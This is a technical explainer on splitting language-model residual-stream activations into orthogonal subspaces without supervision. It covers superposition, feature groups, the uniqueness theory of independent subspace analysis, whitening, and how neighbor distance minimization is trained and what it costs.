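# Unsupervised partitioning of the residual stream into orthogonal subspaces

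## What an orthogonal partition is and why a model might have one

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms that vector layer by layer to predict the next token. The vector carries several kinds of information at once, such as the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Unsupervised partitioning tries to separate these kinds of information. It is an approach within mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. Its methods rotate the vector space and divide it into mutually perpendicular subspaces, with the aim that each subspace carries one kind of information. They use only the vectors, and nobody specifies in advance what to look for. The main method is neighbor distance minimization (NDM). *Decomposing Representation Space into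 Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) introduced NDM and applied it to GPT-2 Small and to two newer models with roughly 1.5 and 2 billion parameters.

### The residual stream, features and superposition

Language models of this kind are transformers, which are stacks of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how information passes between the layers. A token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and the stream's value at one layer and one position is called an activation. Activations have hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

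Layers read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, in which every output number is a weighted sum of input numbers. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every weight matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of an activation to mean anything by itself. Information can lie along any direction. It can also lie in separate regions. An attention head, which moves information from one token position to another, often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to subspaces that never interact. Space is still scarce, because a typical layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons that can write to the stream as it has dimensions.

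A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the previous token is *the*". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. A d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

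Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x lists the strengths of z features. A matrix W squeezes them into d dimensions, with d smaller than z, and the network then tries to restore the original list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two of these directions, so an entry of zero means that the two features are perpendicular.

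*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest instance, which stores two features in one dimension with W = [1, −1]. The first feature pushes h up and the second pushes it down, so when only one is active, the sign of h shows which one it is, and the ReLU recovers its strength exactly. If both are active at full strength, h is zero and both appear absent. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, at angles of 120 degrees. When one is active, the other two receive a negative signal, which the ReLU removes. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

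### Rotate, then cut

An orthogonal partition consists of a d × d orthogonal matrix R and a dimension configuration c = [d₁, …, d_S], which is a list of S block sizes that add up to d. Orthogonal means that RᵀR is the identity, so R rotates the space, and possibly reflects it, without changing any length or angle. To apply the partition to an activation h, one computes ĥ = Rh and cuts its coordinates into consecutive blocks, with the first d₁ coordinates in block 1, the next d₂ in block 2, and so on. Block s is the subspace activation ĥ⁽ˢ⁾. For example, with d = 12 and c = [6, 6], the first six coordinates of Rh form one subspace activation and the last six form the other.

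Multiplying ĥ by Rᵀ returns the original activation, so no information is lost. The squared length of h equals the sum of the squared lengths of its blocks. The same R and c apply to every activation. A six-dimensional block may contain twenty overlapping feature directions, and the partition groups them together without separating them from one another.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-neuron example to show why the rotation is necessary. The network computes the logical AND of two truth values, and its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Each hidden neuron therefore holds a mixture of both values, so treating one neuron as "the first value" leads to wrong predictions about the network's behavior. Rotating back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate equal exactly one of the two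 values.

Geiger and colleagues used this idea in distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation much like R but with supervision. The researcher writes down a small algorithm the network might implement, with named intermediate variables. The method then runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both activations, copies the block meant for one variable from source to base, rotates back and lets the network finish. The algorithm gives the answer expected if that variable alone had changed, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match. In one experiment, the network received a sequence w, x, y, z and had to say whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. With those two equalities as the variables, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation under which every swap had the predicted effect.

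*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as "testing the hypothesis" that a state vector can be transformed into orthogonal subspaces that encode interpretable variables. In the original method, a person had to supply the hypothesis and search manually for the right block size. Boundless DAS, the extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the block size, but a person still has to supply the variables.

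That dependence is a problem even when the search succeeds, because the search can confirm a variable that is coarser than what the network stores. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues looked for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as *dog* entails *mammal*, and again found a perfect match. Closer analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words, from which the entailment follows.

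A method that works "without labels" has only a large collection of activations, with no hypothesized algorithm, predicted answers or annotations of the inputs, so it has to use some regularity in how those activations are distributed.

### Why exclusive features would share a subspace

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition requires sparsity, meaning that most features must be absent most of the time. They split the network's error by the number of features active at once. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature account for most of the total error. When exactly one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so that interference adds no error.

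Huang and Hahn argue that a more fundamental condition may lie behind this, mutual exclusiveness, which means that at most one feature in some set is active at a time. For the one-dimensional example, Shi and colleagues calculate that if two on-or-off features are independent and each is active with probability p, the ReLU readout recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That fraction is 0.99 when p is 0.01, 0.57 when p is 0.3, and 0 when p is 0.5. The readout fails only when both features are active, so if they exclude each other, recovery is exact even when each is active half the time. Exclusiveness therefore prevents collisions even among common features, though only within the set where it holds, while sparsity makes collisions unlikely by making every feature rare.

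A feature group is a set of mutually exclusive features, and Huang and Hahn think such groups are pervasive in language. For example, the previous token cannot be both *the* and another token, the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob, and two digits cannot sum to both 5 and 6. Each group resembles a variable in a program, and its features are the variable's possible values.

In the idealized case, features fall into groups such that each activation is a sum of at most one feature from each group, and features in different groups are independent. Overlap between features in the same group does little damage because they are never active together, so training can pack them tightly. Features from different groups are often active together, so overlap between them would corrupt both. We should therefore expect the groups to occupy orthogonal subspaces, with superposition only within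 each subspace.

Elhage and colleagues found parts of this in 2022. They trained toy networks on "anticorrelated feature sets", which follow the same rule that at most one member is active at a time, and the members ended up pointing in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together became perpendicular when there were enough dimensions. Perpendicular subspaces appeared even when the features were independent and the data had no groups. For instance, three features formed a triangle in a plane, and two others pointed in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis.

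Huang and Hahn use that same shape to explain their method. Three features of one group lie in the xy plane and two features of another lie along the z axis. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, attach names and numbers to the same arrangement:

| | rock | paper | scissors | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | ½ | ½ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | √3/2 | −√3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
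| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose an activation records one rock-paper-scissors hand and one coin. Rock with heads is (½, √3/2, 1), and rock with tails is (½, √3/2, −1). If we split the space into xy and z, the xy block depends only on the hand and the z block only on the coin. Even if the strengths vary, the points in the xy block fall on just three lines running out from the origin. If we instead split the space into xz and y, the xz block changes with the coin and also when rock becomes scissors, but it is identical for rock and paper. The hand is now spread over both blocks and shares one of them with the coin. With varying strengths, the points fill areas of the xz plane instead of lying on lines. NDM looks for the rotation that makes points bunch together as they do under the correct split.

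A subspace shared by mutually exclusive features is not necessarily meaningful. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week, from features that share them only because they rarely occur together, like "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". A network could pack those two together to save space, and a correct partition would then put both in one block even though they are not values of a common variable.

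### Toy networks with built-in groups

To test the geometric prediction, Huang and Hahn trained the toy network above on data with feature groups. In the main run, the network had 12 dimensions to store 40 features, split into two groups of 20. For each input, each group independently had a 25% chance of having no active features. Otherwise, one of its features, picked at random, received a strength between 0 and 1. All features counted equally in the error.

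The trained network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. In WᵀW, every product between features of different groups was zero, while features of the same group overlapped. Each group occupied a subspace of about 5 dimensions, a fourfold compression. Some error is unavoidable at that compression, because at most ten directions in five-dimensional space can avoid positive overlap with one another. About two of the 12 dimensions were left spare, and any partition must still assign them to blocks because its block sizes must add up to 12. Given only the activations, NDM later recovered the two groups as blocks of six dimensions.

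Huang and Hahn then varied the number of groups, their sizes, the space available and how often a group was silent.

| Features | Dimensions | Each group silent | Variance unexplained | Groups perpendicular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 | 12 | 25% | 0.059 | Yes |
| 20 + 20 | 12 | 0% or 50% | 0.028 in both | Yes |
| 20 + 20 | 12 | 75% | 0.035 | Only roughly |
| 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 | 16 | 25% | 0.016 | Yes, and partly within groups |
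| 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 | 12 | 25% | 0.066 | Yes |
| 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 | 10 | 25% | 0.166 | No, the two groups of 15 overlap |
| 80 + 80 | 32 | 25% | 0.025 | Yes |
| 40 + 80 + 120 + 160 | 64 | 25% | 0.033 | Yes |

The structure persists with ten times as many features, but it weakens when groups are mostly inactive. When each group is inactive 25% of the time, both are active on 56% of inputs, so overlap between them would often hurt reconstruction. At 75%, both are active on only 6% of inputs, and small overlaps appear. The network still reconstructs its input well, so poor training doesn't explain the overlaps. For language models, this suggests that the argument is strongest for variables that nearly always have a value, like the current token or the position. The sum of two digits has no value on most text, so a model could let it share dimensions with another equally rare variable.

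With four groups in 10 dimensions, there is too little room to give every group its own subspace, and the two groups of 15 features overlap. Their individual features are the rarest, each active on 5% of inputs compared with 15% for a feature in a group of 5, so representing them poorly increases the loss least. Given the demand on the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, a similar shortage seems quite possible in real models. At 16 dimensions, there is enough room that some features become perpendicular even to members of their own group.

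Huang and Hahn built the group structure into the data for all of these networks. The experiments therefore show what geometry results when a model's features come in exclusive, independent groups and the model has enough dimensions, but they are not evidence that a language model's features come in such groups.

### Factored transformers and correlated words

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, reach a similar expectation without relying on exclusive features. They generated token sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, the five outputs combine into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the token shows that it has parts. To predict well, a network must track the probable state of every process. Each state takes three dimensions to describe, or two because probabilities sum to one. Tracking all combinations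 of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately, in its own perpendicular subspace, takes 5 × 2 = 10. Separate tracking loses no information as long as the processes evolve independently given the observed token.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on next-token prediction, most of them with four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, whereas the joint scheme would have needed 135. Versions with 480 dimensions, wide enough for the full joint scheme, gave similar results. In further runs, they added dependencies that made separate tracking less accurate. The networks still learned the separate form first and only later used more dimensions. This is better evidence than the toy autoencoders provide, because these are real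 transformers with the ordinary training objective. But the researchers again built the hidden parts into the data, and the models are tiny.

In real text, unlike in both sets of experiments, the variables are correlated. The topic of a passage affects which token comes next, so the "topic" group and the "current token" group are not independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together often ended up with overlapping directions. The directions for *December* and *Christmas* partly align, so the presence of one word helps the network reconstruct the other. For 81% of the samples containing *Beatles*, the network reconstructed that word better in context than when it was the only word present. Interference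 here carries information, so features that co-occur have a reason to share a direction. This conflicts with the step in Huang and Hahn's argument that makes co-occurring features perpendicular.

How far the two results conflict depends on how much room the network has and how it is trained. Prieto and colleagues found the sharing most pronounced when compression was severe or when training penalized large weights (weight decay, a common practice with language models), and the month names moved toward perpendicular directions as the network got wider. In smaller models, Elhage and colleagues had also found that correlated features became perpendicular if there was room and lay side by side if there was not. A network that compresses word lists is also very different from a language model. Still, if two variables in a language model are strongly correlated and the residual stream is crowded,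 their subspaces may not be perpendicular, and then no orthogonal partition separates them cleanly. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that they assume strong orthogonality and say this may be one reason they found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces in GPT-2 Small.

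## When there is a single correct partition to find

Correlated variables can keep an orthogonal partition from separating anything cleanly. But even if a model's variables were exactly independent, several partitions might fit the activations equally well, and then the activations alone wouldn't be enough to tell which subspace belongs to which variable. Signal processing researchers studied this problem, which they call independent subspace analysis (ISA), long before anyone applied it to language models. They have proved when it has a single answer.

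### Independent subspace analysis

In *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2007) use a cocktail party to illustrate the problem. Several groups of people are talking, each about its own topic, and microphones pick up mixtures of all the voices. Voices within one conversation depend on each other, while separate conversations are independent. The task is to recover the conversations from the recordings alone.

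In symbols, x = As, where the vector s stacks the sources s₁, …, s_k and A is an unknown invertible matrix that mixes them. Each source consists of one or more numbers. The sources are independent, but the numbers within a source need not be. Given many samples of x, the goal is to find a matrix W such that Wx splits into independent blocks. For a language model, x is an activation and each source is a variable such as the previous token. The columns of A that belong to a source span the subspace to which the model writes it. If every source is a single number, this is the problem solved by independent component analysis (ICA), an older and better-known method.

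In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis (2006) credits Jean-François Cardoso with introducing the general problem in 1998, using geometric arguments but without proving that the solution is unique. In 2000, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer worked out a special case in which all groups have the same size and applied it to natural images. One later algorithm, like NDM, used nearest-neighbor distances. Most of this work fixed the group size in advance or assumed a particular form of dependence inside each group. Neither is realistic for a language model, since nobody knows beforehand how many dimensions encode the previous token.

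### Irreducible components and the uniqueness theorem

Theis changed the definition of ISA so that blocks no longer need a fixed size. An independent component of x is a part y such that some invertible linear map turns x into (y, z), with y and z independent. A component is irreducible if it contains no smaller independent component. ISA then means finding a matrix W for which Wx consists of independent, irreducible blocks whose sizes depend on the data.

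The blocks have to be irreducible because several partitions can have independent blocks. Suppose three independent coin flips are recorded along the x, y and z axes. We could group the first two coins and keep the third separate, group the last two and keep the first separate, or leave the whole space as one block. All of these give independent blocks, but only the split into three single coins gives irreducible ones.

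An irreducible block can have several dimensions. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a hand of fixed strength occupies one of three points in a plane. If two independent coordinates that both vary could describe its position, each would take at least two values and every combination would occur, giving at least four points. There are only three, so the hand is irreducible, and the correct partition has a two-dimensional block for the hand and a one-dimensional block for the coin.

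By Theis's theorem, if x has finite covariance and no independent component of x is Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve), then an ISA of x exists and is unique, apart from reordering blocks of the same size and applying any invertible linear map within a block. These changes are unavoidable because they don't affect whether the blocks are independent. An orthogonal partition leaves the same freedom, because rotating the coordinates inside a block doesn't change which subspace it is. The theorem therefore determines all that a partition needs, which is the number of blocks, their sizes and where they lie, but not which direction inside the hand's block means "rock".

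Theis only briefly sketched the proof. Gutch and Theis (2007) still described a general proof as an open question in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, and sketched one, again with irreducibility as the key condition and no restriction on group sizes. Gutch and Theis (2012) addressed the same question in a journal paper, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*.

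### Why Gaussian components are an exception

Suppose x and y are independent coin flips, each either +1 or −1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. The second coordinate is zero when the coins agree, and the first is zero when they differ. Each new coordinate therefore carries information about the other, which shows that this rotation is wrong.

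If we replace the coins with two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. The two coordinates therefore remain independent under every rotation, and no amount of data can identify the original axes.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that, for one-dimensional sources of which at most one is Gaussian and none is constant, any linear map that produces independent coordinates recovers the original sources up to order and scale. A single Gaussian source can still be recovered because there is no second one to mix it with. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates the result.

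Unequal variances identify the original axes only if we allow nothing but rotations. If the two Gaussians have variances 4 and 1, most rotations make them correlated, and only the original axes keep them independent. But if we can also rescale the variables, halving the first makes the variances equal, and then every rotation keeps them independent. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that, for Gaussians of unit variance, a matrix B keeps them independent whenever BBᵀ is diagonal.

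Theis also proved a version of the theorem that allows Gaussian components by grouping them into one part that is independent of everything else. The decomposition is then unique up to reordering the components and applying invertible maps within each component and within the Gaussian part. If 30 dimensions of a residual stream contained only Gaussian noise, ISA would identify those 30 dimensions as a whole, but any further division of them would be arbitrary. Theis tested this on five-dimensional mixtures of two Gaussian sources, one uniform source and one irreducible two-dimensional source. With 100,000 samples per mixture, the Gaussian part separated almost perfectly from the rest in 99 of 100 runs.

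Real activations are far from Gaussian in many directions. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B and measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large when activity along a direction is usually near zero but occasionally very high. Projections of the activations onto random directions were nearly Gaussian. A sum of many small independent contributions tends to look Gaussian whatever the contributions are, so this result doesn't imply that the stream contains a Gaussian component. The directions found by ICA had much higher kurtosis, including 298 for one that responds to the word *after*.

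Some Gaussian remainder is still possible. With a million activations per layer, 10 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small passed Liu and Han's convergence test, which allows up to 5% of the directions to remain unsettled. A nearly Gaussian remainder would produce unsettled directions because it has no preferred directions for the method to find. Other difficulties could also produce them, and Liu and Han did not test for the cause.

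### Perpendicular in which coordinates?

The uniqueness theorem allows W to be any invertible matrix. NDM searches only over rotations, so it also requires the model to write independent variables to orthogonal subspaces.

Suppose a model writes one coin along the direction (1, 0) and an independent coin along (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. The coins are non-Gaussian, so the theorem guarantees a unique decomposition. The coordinate x − y depends only on the first coin, and y depends only on the second, but these two readouts are not perpendicular. The axis perpendicular to x − y is x + y, which depends on both coins. The four possible activations form a slanted parallelogram, and two perpendicular coordinates could be independent only if the activations formed a rectangle. No rotation turns this parallelogram into a rectangle, so no orthogonal partition of the raw space separates the coins.

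The usual remedy in ICA and ISA is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. One subtracts the mean, writes the covariance matrix as C = UDUᵀ, with U orthogonal and D diagonal, and computes x′ = D^(−1/2)Uᵀx. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.31 along the line halfway between the two writing directions and 0.54 perpendicular to it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation widens the angle between the writing directions from 45 to 90 degrees, and a rotation can then separate the coins.

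| Coins | Raw activation | Whitened | Whitened, then rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (1.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1, −1 | (0.29, −0.71) | (0, −1.41) | (1, −1) |
| −1, +1 | (−0.29, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1) |
| −1, −1 | (−1.71, −0.71) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Szabó and colleagues show why this always works. Since invertible maps within a source are free anyway, we can assume that the sources themselves have the identity matrix I as their covariance. Let M = D^(−1/2)UᵀA be the matrix that mixes them after whitening. Then

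I = cov(x′) = M cov(s) Mᵀ = MMᵀ,

so M is orthogonal. ISA on whitened data is therefore a search over rotations for the one that makes the blocks least dependent. The measure of dependence is total correlation, the sum of the blocks' entropies minus the entropy of the whole, which is zero when all blocks are independent.

Whitening cannot separate two independent one-dimensional sources if the model writes them along exactly the same direction, because only their sum reaches the activation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) therefore merges such sources before stating any uniqueness result.

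We also can't infer how the model arranges its variables from the fact that they are perpendicular after whitening. The derivation assumed only that the sources are uncorrelated, so whitening makes any uncorrelated variables perpendicular, however the model wrote them. Undoing the whitening returns the subspaces to their original angles, so they no longer form an orthogonal partition of the residual stream.

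Huang and Hahn do not describe a whitening step. NDM rotates the raw activations, so the claim that the subspaces are orthogonal is a hypothesis about the model. The argument from interference supports this hypothesis, because interference depends on dot products in the raw space.

In practice, raw and whitened activations have very different geometry. The variances that Huang and Hahn list for one layer of GPT-2 Small imply that 32 of the 768 principal directions hold about 78% of the variance. On average, each of those 32 has roughly 200 times the variance of each of the 192 lowest-variance directions. Whitening would give all 768 directions equal variance, including any that contain mostly noise.

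If the hypothesis fails for some variables, the raw space may still have a best orthogonal partition, though a coarser one. When there is no Gaussian component, every block of an independent partition must consist of whole irreducible components. Components that are not perpendicular must share a block, as must any linked by a chain of such pairs. Grouping the components this way gives a unique finest orthogonal partition into independent blocks. For the two slanted coins, this partition has one block, the whole plane. A large block could therefore hold several unrelated variables whose subspaces are not all perpendicular.

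### When the parts are only roughly independent

All of this assumes that exactly independent components exist. Theis warns that if they don't, a decomposition into groups that are only "as independent as possible" is not unique and depends on the criterion and the algorithm. Huang and Hahn use the same phrase to describe what NDM looks for.

The criterion can decide the outcome. For example, suppose B is a fair coin, and A and C are two other coins that each match B 90% of the time, independently of each other. The model represents the three coins along perpendicular axes. A and B share 0.53 bits of information, as do B and C, while A and C share 0.32 bits.

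If we require two blocks, grouping A with B is exactly as good as grouping B with C, since either choice leaves 0.53 bits shared between the blocks. If we instead merge any two blocks that share more than 0.6 bits, nothing merges and we get three blocks. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, all three coins end up in one block.

The choice of algorithm can matter as well. Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional one, the same sizes as the hand and the coin, and ran three standard ICA algorithms on the mixture 100 times. ICA assumes that every source is one-dimensional, which was not true here, and none of the algorithms ever recovered the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax still separated the two subspaces correctly once their output coordinates were regrouped, but FastICA did not.

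Theis's warning almost certainly applies to language-model activations. Topic and current token are correlated, and many other pairs of variables probably are too. Huang and Hahn merge two subspaces only when the estimated mutual information between them exceeds a positive threshold, so they accept some remaining dependence. Under the exact definition, the whole residual stream might be a single irreducible component, and the theorem's unique partition would then leave it undivided.

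The solution can still be unique when the sources are dependent in some ways. For one-dimensional sources, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) found in *Beyond independent component analysis* that pairwise mean independence is enough and that no weaker condition is. Pairwise mean independence means that knowing one source does not change the average value of another. In the paper's simulations, enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse. But topic and current token probably fail even this weaker condition, because a passage about cooking makes some tokens more likely and so shifts the average of the vector that encodes the token.

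Whether subspaces are independent also depends on the collection of activations, so a different corpus can have a different best partition. Huang and Hahn found that partitions learned from activations on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, did worse in their tests than partitions learned from activations on MiniPile. They suspect that MiniPile's greater diversity helped.

Finite samples are a further difficulty, because the theorem assumes that we know the distribution exactly. In another of Theis's simulations, the true block sizes were 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Given 10,000 samples, the algorithm split one of the two-dimensional sources in half and returned sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The result was also sensitive to the threshold below which dependences were treated as zero. This problem had ten dimensions and exactly independent sources, which made it much easier than partitioning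 a residual stream with hundreds of dimensions.

### Whether repeated runs agree

Even if the best partition of real activations is not unique in theory, training might still find similar subspaces on every run. Comparing the subspaces from several random seeds would test this. Huang and Hahn do not report such a comparison, and some of their results suggest that partitions could differ between runs.

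In toy networks, where a correct partition exists, the rotation usually got stuck at a point where one subspace mixed two feature groups. Longer training did not help, so the method adds a step that randomly re-mixes poorly performing subspaces. In GPT-2 Small, with the lowest merging threshold and the largest neighbor search, waiting 8,000 training steps between rounds of merging instead of 4,000 changed the number of subspaces in the four layers studied from 5, 6, 5 and 6 to 9 in every layer.

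Huang and Hahn also tried a variant of NDM that starts from the whole space and splits it. Splitting 100 dimensions into 25 and 75 gave quite different results from splitting them into 75 and 25, although the two problems are mathematically the same. They concluded that "initialization matters a lot". Standard NDM always starts from the unrotated space, so two runs with different seeds would share a starting point. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between runs that start from random rotations.

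In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this kind of test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each activation as a sparse sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most of the variation in recurrence was between directions that appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group that appeared in almost none.

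The directions that did not recur still spanned much the same subspace in each run. A classifier trained to recognize them in one run worked almost as well on another. This suggests that subspaces can be reproducible even where individual directions are not, which is encouraging for partitioning. But the evidence is indirect, because the shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream, much larger than any block NDM found in its best partition of GPT-2 Small. Two subspaces of that size overlap heavily even if chosen at random.

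## Learning the rotation by minimizing neighbor distances

NDM searches for a rotation R that minimizes the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor within each subspace. This distance can be computed from activations alone, and it falls as the subspaces become more independent. During training, NDM also merges subspaces that remain dependent, which changes the dimension configuration (the number and sizes of the subspaces). Between merges, only R changes.

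### The objective

Suppose we have N activations h₁, …, h_N and a configuration with S blocks. As before, ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of Rhₙ that lies in block s. For each activation n and each block s, let n* be the index of the nearest other activation in that block:

n* = the m ≠ n that minimizes ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₘ⁽ˢ⁾‖

NDM then looks for the R that solves

minimize (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

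The double bars stand for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The loss is therefore the average distance to the nearest neighbor, added up over the blocks.

An activation can have a different nearest neighbor in every block. For example, in a block that encodes only the current token, the nearest neighbor of a *cat* at position 50 might be a *cat* at position 400 of another text. In a block that encodes only the position, it might be an *of* at position 50. Both matches are easy to find. If a block mixed token and position, a close match would have to be another *cat* near position 50, which is much rarer, so the nearest neighbor would usually be farther away.

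The method works only because it uses just the nearest neighbor. If we instead averaged the squared distance to every other activation, the squared distances in the blocks would add up to the squared distance in the whole space. Rotation doesn't change that total, so every R would get the same score.

Rotating the coordinates within a single block doesn't change the loss either. A rotation of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 degrees of freedom. Training starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions, so 11,904 of those degrees of freedom only rotate coordinates within a block. NDM has to learn the other 282,624, which mix different blocks.

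### One training step

Comparing every pair in a large collection of activations at every step would cost too much, so Huang and Hahn estimate the loss from small batches. They keep the activations in a buffer and start from R = I, the unrotated space. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations, the queries, out of the buffer and rotate them with the current R.
2. Read a large pool of other activations from the buffer, chunk by chunk, and rotate those too. For each query and each subspace, remember the closest candidate so far. Gradient tracking is off, so the program can discard each chunk once it has made the comparisons.
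3. Take the winning candidates in their original form and rotate them again, this time with gradient tracking on.
4. Recompute the distance from each query to its winner in each subspace, and average over queries and subspaces.
5. Update R by gradient descent.

Queries are permanently removed from the buffer, while candidates stay and can be reused at later steps. The formula above sums over subspaces; averaging instead only divides the loss by a constant.

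An ordinary gradient step would not keep R orthogonal, so the optimizer could reduce every distance just by shrinking the activations. To prevent this, the optimizer adjusts unconstrained numbers, from which the program computes a matrix that is always orthogonal. Libraries such as PyTorch include this kind of parametrization. Faivishevsky and Goldberger describe a simple version in *ICA based on a Smooth Estimation of the Differential Entropy*, where they build the full rotation from plane rotations, one for each pair of axes, and let the optimizer choose the angles freely.

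Let Δ be the difference between a query and its nearest neighbor in block s, and let Rₛ be the rows of R that produce block s. The distance in that block is ‖RₛΔ‖, so a gradient step that reduces it turns the block away from the direction of Δ. The rotation preserves the length of Δ, so whatever leaves block s moves into other blocks. This usually doesn't increase the loss there, because the query has different nearest neighbors in those blocks. In the example of the two *cat* activations, Δ consists of whatever differs between them, such as position and topic, and the step moves this information out of the token block.

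### Settings and cost

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used batches of 128 queries and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0003. They tried three sizes for the candidate pool, which they call the search number: 2¹⁴, 5 × 2¹⁴ and 25 × 2¹⁴ (409,600). They allowed at most 100,000 steps, but runs usually ended earlier because no pair of subspaces remained dependent enough to merge.

Each site, meaning one place in one layer of the model, has its own separately trained partition. The table shows the resources used per site with the largest search number, on a single H100 GPU. The unit size is the dimension of the small, equal-sized blocks that training starts from.

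| Model | Unit size | Steps before stopping | H100 hours per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32 | about 80,000 | about 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | about 80,000 | about 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72 | about 50,000 | about 8 |

A run of 80,000 steps uses about 10 million queries and rotates about 33 billion candidates, counting repeats. Rotating a candidate takes about d² multiplications, while comparing it with 128 queries takes about 128d. For GPT-2 Small, rotation therefore takes about six times as many multiplications as comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, twice as many as GPT-2 Small, so rotating a candidate takes four times as many multiplications, which matches the difference in running time.

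With a fixed compute budget, a larger pool means fewer training steps. Huang and Hahn do not determine the best balance between the two.

They also tried cosine distance, which compares the directions of two subspace activations and ignores their lengths. This required weighting each subspace by its dimension, because otherwise training favored the small subspaces and somewhat neglected the large ones. Euclidean distance worked about as well or better, so they kept it.

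### How neighbor distances estimate entropy

The argument from feature groups explains why the correct rotation should bring neighbors closer together. Huang and Hahn also offer a second justification, which they call heuristic and which doesn't need feature groups. They argue that minimizing neighbor distances roughly minimizes the total correlation between the blocks:

C = Σₛ H(ĥ⁽ˢ⁾) − H(ĥ)

Here H is the entropy, −∫ f log f, of a continuous variable with density f. It is high when the variable spreads out evenly over a large region and low, possibly negative, when it concentrates in a small one. Applying an invertible matrix W to a random vector changes its entropy by log |det W|. This is zero for a rotation, so H(ĥ) is the same for every R. Reducing the sum of the blocks' entropies therefore reduces C by the same amount. Faivishevsky and Goldberger used this argument to learn rotations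 for ICA, where every block has one dimension.

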